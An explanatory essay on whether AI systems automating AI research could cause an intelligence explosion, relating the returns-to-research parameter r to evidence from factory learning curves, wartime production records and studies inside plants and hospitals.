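# What firm learning curves and research productivity say about recursive self-improvement in AI

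## What reinvesting cognitive effort means and how its returns are measured

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of improvement better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits the mechanism into two parts: AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Similar feedback already occurs in chip design, where better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. Firms have also long grown more efficient by gaining experience and paying for research, though later gains have usually cost them more than early ones.

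If AI systems took over AI research, progress might speed up, hold steady or gradually stop. The outcome would depend largely on how much improvement an extra unit of research produces once the easy ideas are gone. Economists and engineers have measured versions of this quantity for decades in factories, laboratories and whole economies.

### Good's argument and the quantity it left out

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

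The premises support the claim that the second machine would be better than the first, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long the third would take. Even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little if each is half the size of the one before.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The investment is more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These yield cognitive labour, which goes into building larger, faster or better-designed minds. The question is whether each round yields enough to keep the process going.

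Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists describe such a pile by its multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed, and k would have been below 1 without them. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had produced the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return per generation and how long a generation lasts.

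Yudkowsky then set out three cases for AI, as points on a spectrum:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Most search problems grow exponentially harder, so a self-improving system gets only logarithmic returns on its work. Reinvesting them adds a little, then almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially. Replacing brains with silicon raises the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted economic doubling times of between a month and a year.
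- **Explosion (prompt k well above 1).** Humans have never been able to spend the proceeds of agriculture or science on bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent investments in itself, and quickly, so its growth should rise sharply above the human curve.

Each case has some historical support, so history alone does not settle the matter. Chess programs gain the same amount of playing strength each time their computing power doubles. World output has grown exponentially. Human evolution did not take longer and longer to produce each noticeable gain in cognition. Yudkowsky concluded that these processes have different causes, and that picking a favourite as the precedent for AI proves little. One has to ask what produced each curve and whether the same cause would still operate when machines do the work.

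Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density on chips, shows why that choice matters. A simple extrapolation continues the trend at one doubling every 18 months. Another, equally simple, starts from the fact that human researchers of constant speed produced the trend. If the researchers themselves ran on the chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe those numbers, but he did think the pace should quicken. The numbers are also doubtful because they assume that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, while Intel, as Yudkowsky also noted, has put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive chips. A model of the process therefore needs a term for rising difficulty.

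### Experience, research and the idea production function

The oldest tool for recording improvement is the learning curve, which relates an organization's cumulative output to its unit cost, labour time or defect rate. It is usually summarized by the progress ratio, which is unit cost after cumulative output doubles as a share of unit cost before. A progress ratio of 80% means that each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by a fifth, which raises output per dollar by about 0.32 doublings. For output per dollar to double each time, unit cost would have to halve.

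However, learning curves track improvement against units produced, not research done. In Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite such curves as indirect support for their model of AI research, because both link exponential growth in some input to exponential improvement. They acknowledge that learning curves are usually explained differently, as the result of workers and organizations learning by doing. For transistors and solar panels, two of the smoothest cases, research spending also grew exponentially, so the curve alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice.

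The corresponding measure for deliberate research is research productivity, the proportional rate of improvement divided by the research effort that produced it. If 100 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and a decade later it takes 200 to maintain that rate, research productivity has halved.

The idea production function puts effort and difficulty into a single formula. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the ways of fitting it to data. It can be written:

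dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the current level of technology, such as how much useful work AI software gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. R is research effort at that moment, measured in researchers or inflation-adjusted spending. The constant δ (delta) converts units of effort into units of progress, but the two exponents matter most.

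The duplication parameter, λ (lambda), describes how much effort remains productive as more people or AI systems work in parallel. Doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results.

Idea difficulty, β (beta), describes how fast further proportional improvement gets harder as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the formula by A makes its role plain:

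growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, a research staff of fixed size produces exponential growth forever. Any β above zero means that ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 1, for example, the growth rate produced by the same staff halves each time A doubles.

### The returns to research effort, r

The two exponents combine into one measure, the returns to research effort (r), which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that r is 1 if doubling the input doubles the output, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples the output.

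To see how r relates to λ and β, take a field in which both effort and technology grow at steady exponential rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. That requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a piece of software's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort spent on it. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so defining r in terms of cumulative effort gives the same number.

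Erdil and colleagues call this the "naive" method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It works best when inputs rise steadily and λ is not small. Fitting λ, β and δ separately takes at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy. A badly chosen measure also distorts the estimate, and better statistics cannot fix that. For a chess program, the input might be the handful of people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count starts from a lower base, so it grows much faster and yields a lower r. Leaving out an input that also grew, such as the computing power used for experiments, attributes to the researchers progress they did not make alone. A is also hard to measure, because nobody observes "software efficiency" directly and an innovation can save a great deal of computation on large problems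 but very little on small ones. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, and these measurement errors are large enough to move an estimate from one side to the other.

The line matters because of what happens when AI systems do the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the step explicit. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, c, then research effort is c times A: doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research labour that the hardware supplies. Substituting cA for R gives:

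growth rate of A = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalize this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by adding up feedback loops. Better technology makes the next idea harder to find, but it also makes AI researchers more productive. Improvement accelerates only if, after both effects, a 1% rise in A increases the speed of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1%. In the simple model, the increase is (1 − β + λ)%, which exceeds 1% when λ > β, the same condition as before.

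Two assumptions carry much of the weight here. One is that cognitive labour alone drives progress. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably matter too, and that if software progress does not make them much cheaper to run, the model overstates the case for runaway growth. (Holding hardware fixed pushes the other way, since in practice companies keep buying chips.)

The other assumption is that a single number can describe how good AI researchers are. Eth and Davidson define a new capability as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this treats researchers as interchangeable. The definition implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection matters when a task is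 beyond a weaker system however many copies work on it. In those cases, an r estimated from efficiency gains alone could miss the most important improvements.

### A worked example

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a deliberately crude model. They assume that hardware is fixed, that all progress consists of equally valuable research papers, and that each automated researcher always writes one paper a month. Progress only reduces the compute each researcher needs, so each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers.

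If one automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, the first doubling takes two months, after which there are two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

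Next, suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. The third takes a little over a month. The table extends both cases one step further and adds the borderline case, in which each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers tripling: papers / months | Papers doubling: papers / months | Papers growing 1.5 times: papers / months |
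|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 / 4.5 | 8 / 2 | 4.5 / 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 / 6.8 | 16 / 2 | 6.8 / 0.8 |

Research gets harder in every column. The plentiful evidence of diminishing returns therefore does not by itself count against an intelligence explosion. It would do so only if it showed difficulty growing faster than the workforce. In this model the workforce doubles each time, so the break-even point is where the number of papers required also doubles.

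More generally, one doubling of A takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Because the workforce is also twice as large, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The value of r is about 0.63 in the column where papers triple and about 1.7 in the column where they grow 1.5 times.

Eth and Davidson apply the rule to an AI system that has just automated all of AI research and whose software first doubles in one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 1, every doubling takes a month. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If that last pattern continued without limit, A would become infinite in less than three months. Eth and Davidson point out that physical limits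 would prevent this, though nobody knows how far above the first such systems those limits are.

The rule assumes no duplication of effort. With duplication, the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is closer to 1, so progress slows down less when r is below 1 and speeds up less when r is above 1. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last at r = 0.7, and 79% as long as the last at r = 3. Eth and Davidson expect duplication to be milder among AI systems than among people, since AI systems can copy themselves and share what they know.

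### Faster progress and accelerating progress

A one-off jump in the pace of research is easy to mistake for a feedback loop. If a company's AI systems multiply its research effort tenfold and then stop improving as researchers, with λ = 0.5 progress becomes about three times as fast, then slows as ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that the arrival of fully automated researchers would cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two. This one-off speed-up would happen whatever the value of r.

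A fizzle in the technical sense, where each doubling takes longer than the last, could still produce very large improvements. In the r = 0.7 case above, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, there would be about 30 doublings in the first year. Eth and Davidson estimate the 2025 pace, including hardware growth, at roughly 6 doublings a year.

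Progress can also accelerate for a time and then stop accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how this might happen. While people do the research, technology grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations of AI systems shrinks and the growth rate rises. If there is a shortest possible generation time, the growth rate stops rising when AI reaches it, and technology grows exponentially again, but much faster. While the growth rate is rising, progress would look like runaway growth, and a formula for runaway growth might fit the data well. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation does not have to shorten the next. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for temporary acceleration, because a feedback loop can weaken when AI runs short of something it cannot replace, such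 as human judgement, data or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capabilities would reach infinity in finite time. If r is constant and above 1, both occur. If r falls towards 1 as technology advances, progress can keep accelerating without capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

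These cases are hard for outside observers to tell apart because external inputs rarely stay constant. If an AI company hires more staff, buys more chips and automates more of its research every quarter, its progress will accelerate under a wide range of values of r, including some well below 1.

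## Production records: how fast factories improve with experience

In most factories, output and machinery were growing and outside technology was improving while costs fell, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from experience. The same difficulty arises with an AI company that hires staff, buys chips and automates its research all at once. Economists have argued over the role of experience in factories since the 1930s, and a few wartime records are detailed enough to give a rough answer.

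### Wright's airframes and the power law

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of what he called "the effect of quantity production on cost". As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of each airplane against its place in the production sequence. He had little to go on: fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other, after years of collecting. On logarithmic scales the points fell roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

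c(N) = c₁ N^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, N is the number of units built so far, and c(N) is the cost of the latest one. The exponent b sets the steepness of the curve. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which is called the progress ratio. Wright's ratio was about 80%, which makes b about 0.32.

(According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis from 1967, Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the airplanes built to date. Most later work tracks the latest unit instead. Under a power law both fall at the same rate after the first few units.)

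The table follows an 80% curve for a product whose first unit costs $100.

| Units built so far | Cost of the latest unit | Fall since the row above | Extra units it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | – | – |
| 2 | $80.00 | $20.00 | 1 |
| 4 | $64.00 | $16.00 | 2 |
| 8 | $51.20 | $12.80 | 4 |
| 16 | $41.00 | $10.20 | 8 |
| 32 | $32.80 | $8.20 | 16 |
| 64 | $26.20 | $6.60 | 32 |
| 128 | $21.00 | $5.20 | 64 |

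The percentage gain is the same in every row, but each row takes twice as much production as the one before. Reaching $10.70 takes 1,024 units.

Wright attributed the decline to workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes disrupting their work, the time for setting up machines being spread over more airplanes, and better tooling that let the plant employ less skilled labour. Mishina points out that this list closely matches the one Adam Smith gave in 1776 to explain why ten pin-makers who divided up the work could make 48,000 pins a day. Smith was writing about the advantages of large scale, which a new factory could enjoy from the start. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his explanations clearly involves learning by an organization.

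### How much progress ratios vary

Later researchers found similar curves in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors, but with very different slopes. The consultancy Strategos reports that the management scholar Pankaj Ghemawat compiled 97 academic studies and found progress ratios mostly between 60% and 90%, averaging about 85%. Ten doublings of output cut unit cost by more than 99% at a ratio of 60%, and by about 65% at a ratio of 90%.

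A 1984 survey by John Dutton and Annie Thomas is the usual reference on this spread in learning rates. The handbook *Learning Curves* (2011) cites it among the evidence that rates differ widely between industries, between organizations in the same industry, and between units of the same organization. Differences in what a factory makes explain only some of this variation. A 1945 study of American shipyards during the Second World War, discussed in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), found that rates of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of vessel within a yard.

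Argote and Epple (1990), in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing*, found that some organizations became remarkably more productive with experience while others showed little or no learning. They attributed this variation to staff turnover, economies of scale, knowledge transferred from other products or firms, and the loss of knowledge within organizations. An 80% curve is common, but producing more does not guarantee it, so there is no standard industrial slope to apply to AI.

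### Why experience and time look alike

A learning curve relates unit cost to cumulative output, so the yearly pace of improvement depends on how fast cumulative output grows. Suppose a plant on an 80% curve builds 100 units every year. Its cumulative output is 100 units after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. Its unit cost therefore falls by a fifth during the second year, by another fifth over the next two years, and by another fifth over the next four. For unit cost to fall by a fifth every year, cumulative output would have to double every year, and soon annual output would too.

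Output in many industries has in fact grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, which makes it hard to find out whether experience matters at all. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out the difficulty. Suppose that cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative output grows at a steady rate g:

c = c₀ e^(−mt) and N = N₀ e^(gt)

Eliminating time, t, gives c = c₀ (N/N₀)^(−m/g), which is Wright's power law with an exponent of m/g. In an example from the economist Matt Clancy, the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to experience. If cumulative output also doubles every two years, the data will fit an 80% learning curve exactly. If output doubles every year instead, the data will fit a curve of about 89%.

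In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) checked how often real industries fit this pattern. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, photovoltaics and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six proposed laws of progress to the data up to a past date, then compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next. One law related cost only to current annual output, as economies of scale would suggest. Another, which they called a generalized Moore's law, assumed that cost fell by a fixed percentage each year.

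Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time trend did almost as well. Forecasting error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The law based on annual output did worse over short horizons, which suggests that past production carries some extra information, but it did well enough overall to suggest that scale matters too. Nagy and colleagues also tested Sahal's explanation directly. In almost every case, cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially, and the exponent calculated as m/g closely matched the one from fitting Wright's law.

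A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one of the two laws produces a large error, the other usually produces an error of similar size in the same direction.

If output stopped growing exponentially, Wright's law predicts that progress would slow, while a time trend predicts that it would continue as before. Forecasts about AI research depend on what happens when growth departs from its trend, and records of steady growth contain very little information about that.

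Buyers' behaviour adds a further complication, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Part of the link between output and cost therefore runs from cost to output. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that as a result the standard method generally overestimates learning. His model, in the version Lafond and colleagues set out, gives

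measured exponent = (a + bd) / (d + εa)

where b is the true effect of experience, a is the rate at which cost would fall without any, d is the growth in demand that price does not explain, and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Take a product with a true b of 0.1, and let a be 5% a year, d be 10% a year and ε be 1. The measured exponent is then 0.4. An analyst would report a progress ratio of 76% when experience alone would have produced 93%.

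### How much of the fall experience causes

The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, were long a textbook case of learning by doing. Labour hours per ship fell steeply, and a well-known 1965 study attributed this to what workers and organizations had learned on the job. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used records in the National Archives to obtain data on investment in the yards and the quality of the ships, which earlier work had lacked.

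A yard that installs better equipment needs fewer hours per ship. If the equipment arrives while cumulative output is rising, a regression on cumulative output mixes the equipment's effect with that of experience. When Thompson added the investment figures, the estimated rate of learning changed markedly. Lafond and colleagues read his result as showing that labour productivity rose mostly because of the added capital. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by lowering quality, so they saved some of the hours by doing less work on each ship.

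Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built at its Plant No. 2 in Seattle. The five airplanes that the plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each, or about 71 worker-years. By August 1944 the figure was down to 15,316. A standard learning curve fits these data well, with a fall of 27.9% for each doubling of cumulative output. But Boeing then cut production, and by December 1944 an airframe took 21,357 hours, almost 40% more than in August. Cumulative output had gone on rising, so a simple learning curve would have predicted a further fall. (Forgetting is one possible explanation, though economists dispute how common it is: Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found strong support for it in aircraft production, while Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, put it near zero for Liberty ships.)

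Mishina concluded that the savings did not come from cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues, using far more wartime data series, found that this conclusion did not hold in general. At Ford, for example, monthly output of the M-20 armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet hours per vehicle kept falling.

The study by Lafond and colleagues is the best available attempt to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In wartime, the US military's purchases depended much more on battlefield needs than on price, which largely removes the effect of cost on output. Production also rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time. The study uses three sets of data and estimates how much of the decline recorded in each was associated with experience and how much with a general time trend. The last column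 of the table converts the estimates for experience into progress ratios.

| Wartime data | Number of series | Share of the decline due to the time trend | Exponent for experience | Progress ratio from experience alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 33% | 0.22 | 86% |
| Unit costs of munitions and equipment | 523 | 60% | 0.055 | 96% |
| Contract price indices by military branch | 7 | 54% | 0.11 | 93% |

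Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. Experience made production cheaper, but by less than the raw curves imply. In the labour data, the simplest regression gives Wright's 20% reduction per doubling of experience, but allowing for a time trend lowers the estimate to 14%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappears there once each branch has its own time trend.

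These estimates may still overstate the effect of practice. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so their estimated effect of experience also includes the effects of any research, engineering or investment that grew along with output.

### Plateaus and missing failures

Unit costs have a lower limit that a simple power law leaves out. Suppose $30 of a product's initial $100 cost is raw material that never gets cheaper, while the other $70 follows an 80% curve. The first doubling of output cuts the total cost by 14%. After ten doublings the unit costs about $37.50, and the next doubling cuts that by only 4%. The cost can never fall below $30, so a power law fitted to the early part of this record will overestimate later savings.

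The B-17's rate of improvement depends heavily on which cost one measures. Labour hours per airframe fell by almost nine tenths, but the price the government paid fell by only 40%. By Mishina's figures, Boeing received $242,200 for its first B-17E and $144,824 for its last B-17G. Materials made up most of the total cost, and the airplane also improved during production. Over the roughly 6,800 bombers of these models, the price fell by an average of about 4% with each doubling of cumulative output.

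Published curves also come disproportionately from products that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of price and production data, but a product that stays expensive is less likely to sell for that long. Few of the technologies in their sample ever had a large drop in annual output. Nagy and colleagues hoped that pooling many series would make the biases random, but pooling doesn't add the missing products. Urban Cruise Ship's *Learning by Doing* describes a similar problem in the literature, where high learning rates are more likely to be published than low ones.

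This problem affects the munitions data less, because the official production handbook listed nearly everything the armed forces bought, and Lafond and colleagues judged the products with cost figures to be reasonably representative. The average progress ratio in these data was about 93%, even before they allowed for a time trend. That implies a much flatter learning curve than the published average, although different kinds of product could explain part of the gap.

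### From progress ratios to r

If unit cost falls as N^(−b), output per dollar rises as N^b, so doubling cumulative output raises output per dollar by b doublings. Treating cumulative output as the effort and output per dollar as the capability therefore gives

r = b = −log₂(p)

where p is the progress ratio. The 80% curve's exponent of 0.32 is also its r, and r reaches 1 only on a 50% curve.

Suppose a factory on an 80% curve spends the same amount on production every month. Its gains feed back into further improvement, because as units get cheaper it builds more of them and gains experience faster. But each halving of unit cost takes about 8.6 times as much output as the last, and the factory is by then producing only twice as fast, so each halving takes about 4.3 times as long. If the first took a month, the next three would take about four months, a year and a half, and more than six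 and a half years.

| Progress ratio | r | Length of each doubling of output per dollar, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (break-even) | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| 60% (steep end of Ghemawat's range) | 0.74 | 1.3 times |
| 72% (B-17 labour hours) | 0.47 | 2.2 times |
| 80% (Wright's airplanes) | 0.32 | 4.3 times |
| 85% (Ghemawat's average) | 0.23 | 9.6 times |
| 90% (flat end of Ghemawat's range) | 0.15 | 48 times |

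None of the measured curves reaches the break-even point, and the wartime estimates for experience alone, between 0.055 and 0.22, are even further below it. If learning by doing were the only way AI systems contributed to their own improvement, progress would slow quickly.

However, real factories rarely put their savings back into learning. Much of Boeing's saving on the B-17 went to the government as a lower price, and renegotiation clauses generally left wartime contractors with profits of 5 to 13%. Ordinary markets have a weaker loop, because lower prices increase sales and more sales bring more experience. In Nordhaus's model, it would run away only if b times ε reached 1. On an 80% curve, that means a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by more than 3%. The fixed-budget factory has an ε of 1.

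The conversion also treats cumulative output as if it were research effort. Suppose that research produced the savings, and that cumulative output doubled every two years while cumulative research doubled only every six. The same fall in cost would then imply an r three times as high, or about 0.97 for an 80% curve. Research could also have grown faster than output, which would lower r. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of chemical products, published in 2000, in which cost followed experience most closely where the company had run research projects on the production process. In such cases cumulative output is partly a stand-in for research, so a progress ratio of 80% doesn't rule out an r above 1 for the research itself.

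A factory can also learn to make a product more cheaply without making the product better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of making a fixed design. The nearest equivalent in AI is making an existing model cheaper to run. That would let a company run more copies of the model on the same chips, but would not make any one copy a better researcher. Boeing's next step was a new design, the larger B-29. In April 1944 the company began converting Plant No. 2 to build it, and the B-17's learning curve does not measure that work.

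## Studies inside plants and hospitals: where improvement comes from and how long it lasts

To tell practice and research apart, researchers have had to go inside organizations and record what people did between one unit and the next. These studies cover few sites, often only one, but they show much more clearly what cumulative output stands for.

Jovanovic (1995) warned that costly investment explains much of what looks like learning by doing. When a plant introduces a new product, it trains the workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets new equipment running. This spending is heaviest at the start, when unit costs also tend to fall fastest, and it has a lasting effect on productivity. But there were so many field examples and experiments that Jovanovic still had a strong impression that learning by doing matters a lot.

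### Practice and deliberate change

Adler and Clark (1991), in *Behind the Learning Curve*, distinguished first-order learning, which comes from repeating a task, from second-order learning, which comes from deliberate changes by managers and engineers. They studied two manufacturing departments at an electronic equipment company and modeled productivity as a function of cumulative output, engineering changes and workforce training. Managers controlled the last two, and both sometimes raised productivity and sometimes disrupted it. For instance, a redesigned part may be easier to assemble, but workers have to give up a familiar routine, and training takes people off the line before it makes them faster.

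An AI workforce would avoid some of this disruption. Once one copy of a model has learned a new procedure, a company can give the skill to every other copy, so it pays for the training only once. But the new procedure may be worse than the old one, and often the only way to find out is to run it.

The chemicals study that Lafond and colleagues cite, *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000), examines more directly whether practice or research lowers costs. It fitted conventional learning curves to 221 specialty chemicals made by one Fortune 500 company, then used the company's cost and research records and insights from its staff to explain why some products' costs fell faster than others. The strongest curves were associated with specific initiatives, particularly process R&D, which is research on how to make a product. The study also reports that production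 experience had generally neither motivated nor informed this research.

Costs still followed cumulative output because products with large past output also had large expected future output, which made research on them more worthwhile. A project that costs $50,000 and saves $1 per kilogram pays off if the company expects to make another 100,000 kilograms, but not if it expects to make only 10,000. The company will therefore run more such projects on its high-volume products, and the costs of those products will fall as output accumulates, even if nobody learns anything from making them.

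This evidence comes from one company, in an industry where practice probably matters less than usual. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* contrasts capital-intensive industries such as chemicals and semiconductors, where engineers keep making small adjustments to the process, with aircraft and shipbuilding, where workers mostly get faster by repeating their tasks. AI development looks more like chemical manufacturing. If so, how fast AI systems could accumulate practice matters less than how good they are at research.

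Cheaper research would also change which projects are worth running. If AI labour cut the cost of the $50,000 project to $5,000, the project would pay off for the low-volume product too. But some of the original $50,000 would be for materials, laboratory equipment and trial batches, and cheaper labour does not reduce those costs.

### Why most quality projects did not help

Deliberate effort doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Behind the Learning Curve* (Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove, 2000), a different paper from Adler and Clark's, examined a decade of quality improvement projects in a steel-wire factory that had adopted Total Quality Management, an approach in which staff at all levels work continuously to reduce defects. The study linked what people learned in each type of project to how the factory's waste rate later changed.

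Only 25% of the projects sped up waste reduction, and the other 75% had no effect or slowed it. In the successful projects, teams had acquired both know-why, an understanding of what caused a problem, and know-how, a remedy shown to work in production. A team with a plausible but untested theory may recommend a change that fails on the factory floor. If a team instead finds a fix by trial and error, it may not know why the fix works, so the fix can stop working when conditions change.

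A company that could pick the useful quarter in advance would get up to four times as much from the same number of projects. AI systems might do some of this by checking proposals against past results and rejecting the weak ones early. That would give progress a one-off boost without changing r, since later improvements could get harder to find as quickly as before.

AI systems could probably supply know-why more easily than know-how. They can read every earlier project report and propose explanations with little effort, but a remedy has to be tested on a working machine. An organization that added AI labour without adding testing capacity could end up with many untested theories.

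Lapré and Van Wassenhove, in *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories* (2001), describe a production line that a firm set up specifically to learn about its own production process through scientific experiments. They call this formal learning, as opposed to learning by doing, and report that it produced huge gains in productivity. But the firm had to commit a whole line to it. The counterpart to that line in AI research is experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test research ideas, and copying the researchers does not create more of it.

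### Where a car plant's knowledge was

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant to study where knowledge ended up after someone acquired it. Average defects per car fell by about two-thirds in the first eight weeks of production and more slowly after that, as a learning curve would predict.

The plant started with one shift of workers and added a second several weeks later. The second shift started with about as few defects as the first had reached by then. If the earlier progress had come mainly from personal skill, the second shift should have repeated many of the first shift's early mistakes.

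Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers had not retained most of the knowledge, even though they were an important channel for acquiring it. This fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Workers ran into problems at hundreds of separate processes along the line, and once a problem was on record, the plant could change a tool, a part or a procedure at that point. Anyone who worked there afterwards benefited from the change. (New workers can also learn by watching experienced ones, so the result does not mean that personal skill was worthless.)

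Being able to copy skills is therefore a smaller advantage over human organizations than it might seem. The plant already had a way to pass on what earlier workers had learned to a few hundred new ones. AI systems would gain most from copying knowledge that is hard to put into a tool or a manual, such as how to judge which of two designs is likely to fail.

The first eight weeks would be harder to shorten. The plant had to build cars to find out which processes produced defects, and any new workforce would have had to do the same. Suppose each round of improvement takes two days to work out a fix and eight days to build enough cars to test it. If AI systems could work out the fix instantly, a round would take eight days instead of ten, and the pace of improvement would rise by only 25%. A simulation could shorten the eight days, but only for faults that it reproduces accurately.

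Much software work has shorter waits, because a program can run thousands of tests in minutes. But AI research has the same problem as the car plant when the test is a long training run or months of customer use.

### Sixteen hospitals learning one operation

How people work together can change the slope of a learning curve even when the task is the same. Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001), in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, studied 16 hospitals that were adopting a new technology for minimally invasive heart surgery. In conventional heart surgery, each team member has a well-established role. The new procedure gave larger roles to the people assisting the surgeon, so the whole team had to relearn how to work together.

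The comparison was close to fair because every hospital had a highly regarded department and every team attended the same three-day course before its first operation. Pisano and colleagues used records of 660 patients to estimate how each hospital's time for a comparable operation changed with experience. Times generally fell, but at significantly different rates. At the fortieth case, the estimated time was 143 minutes at the fastest hospital and 305 minutes at the slowest.

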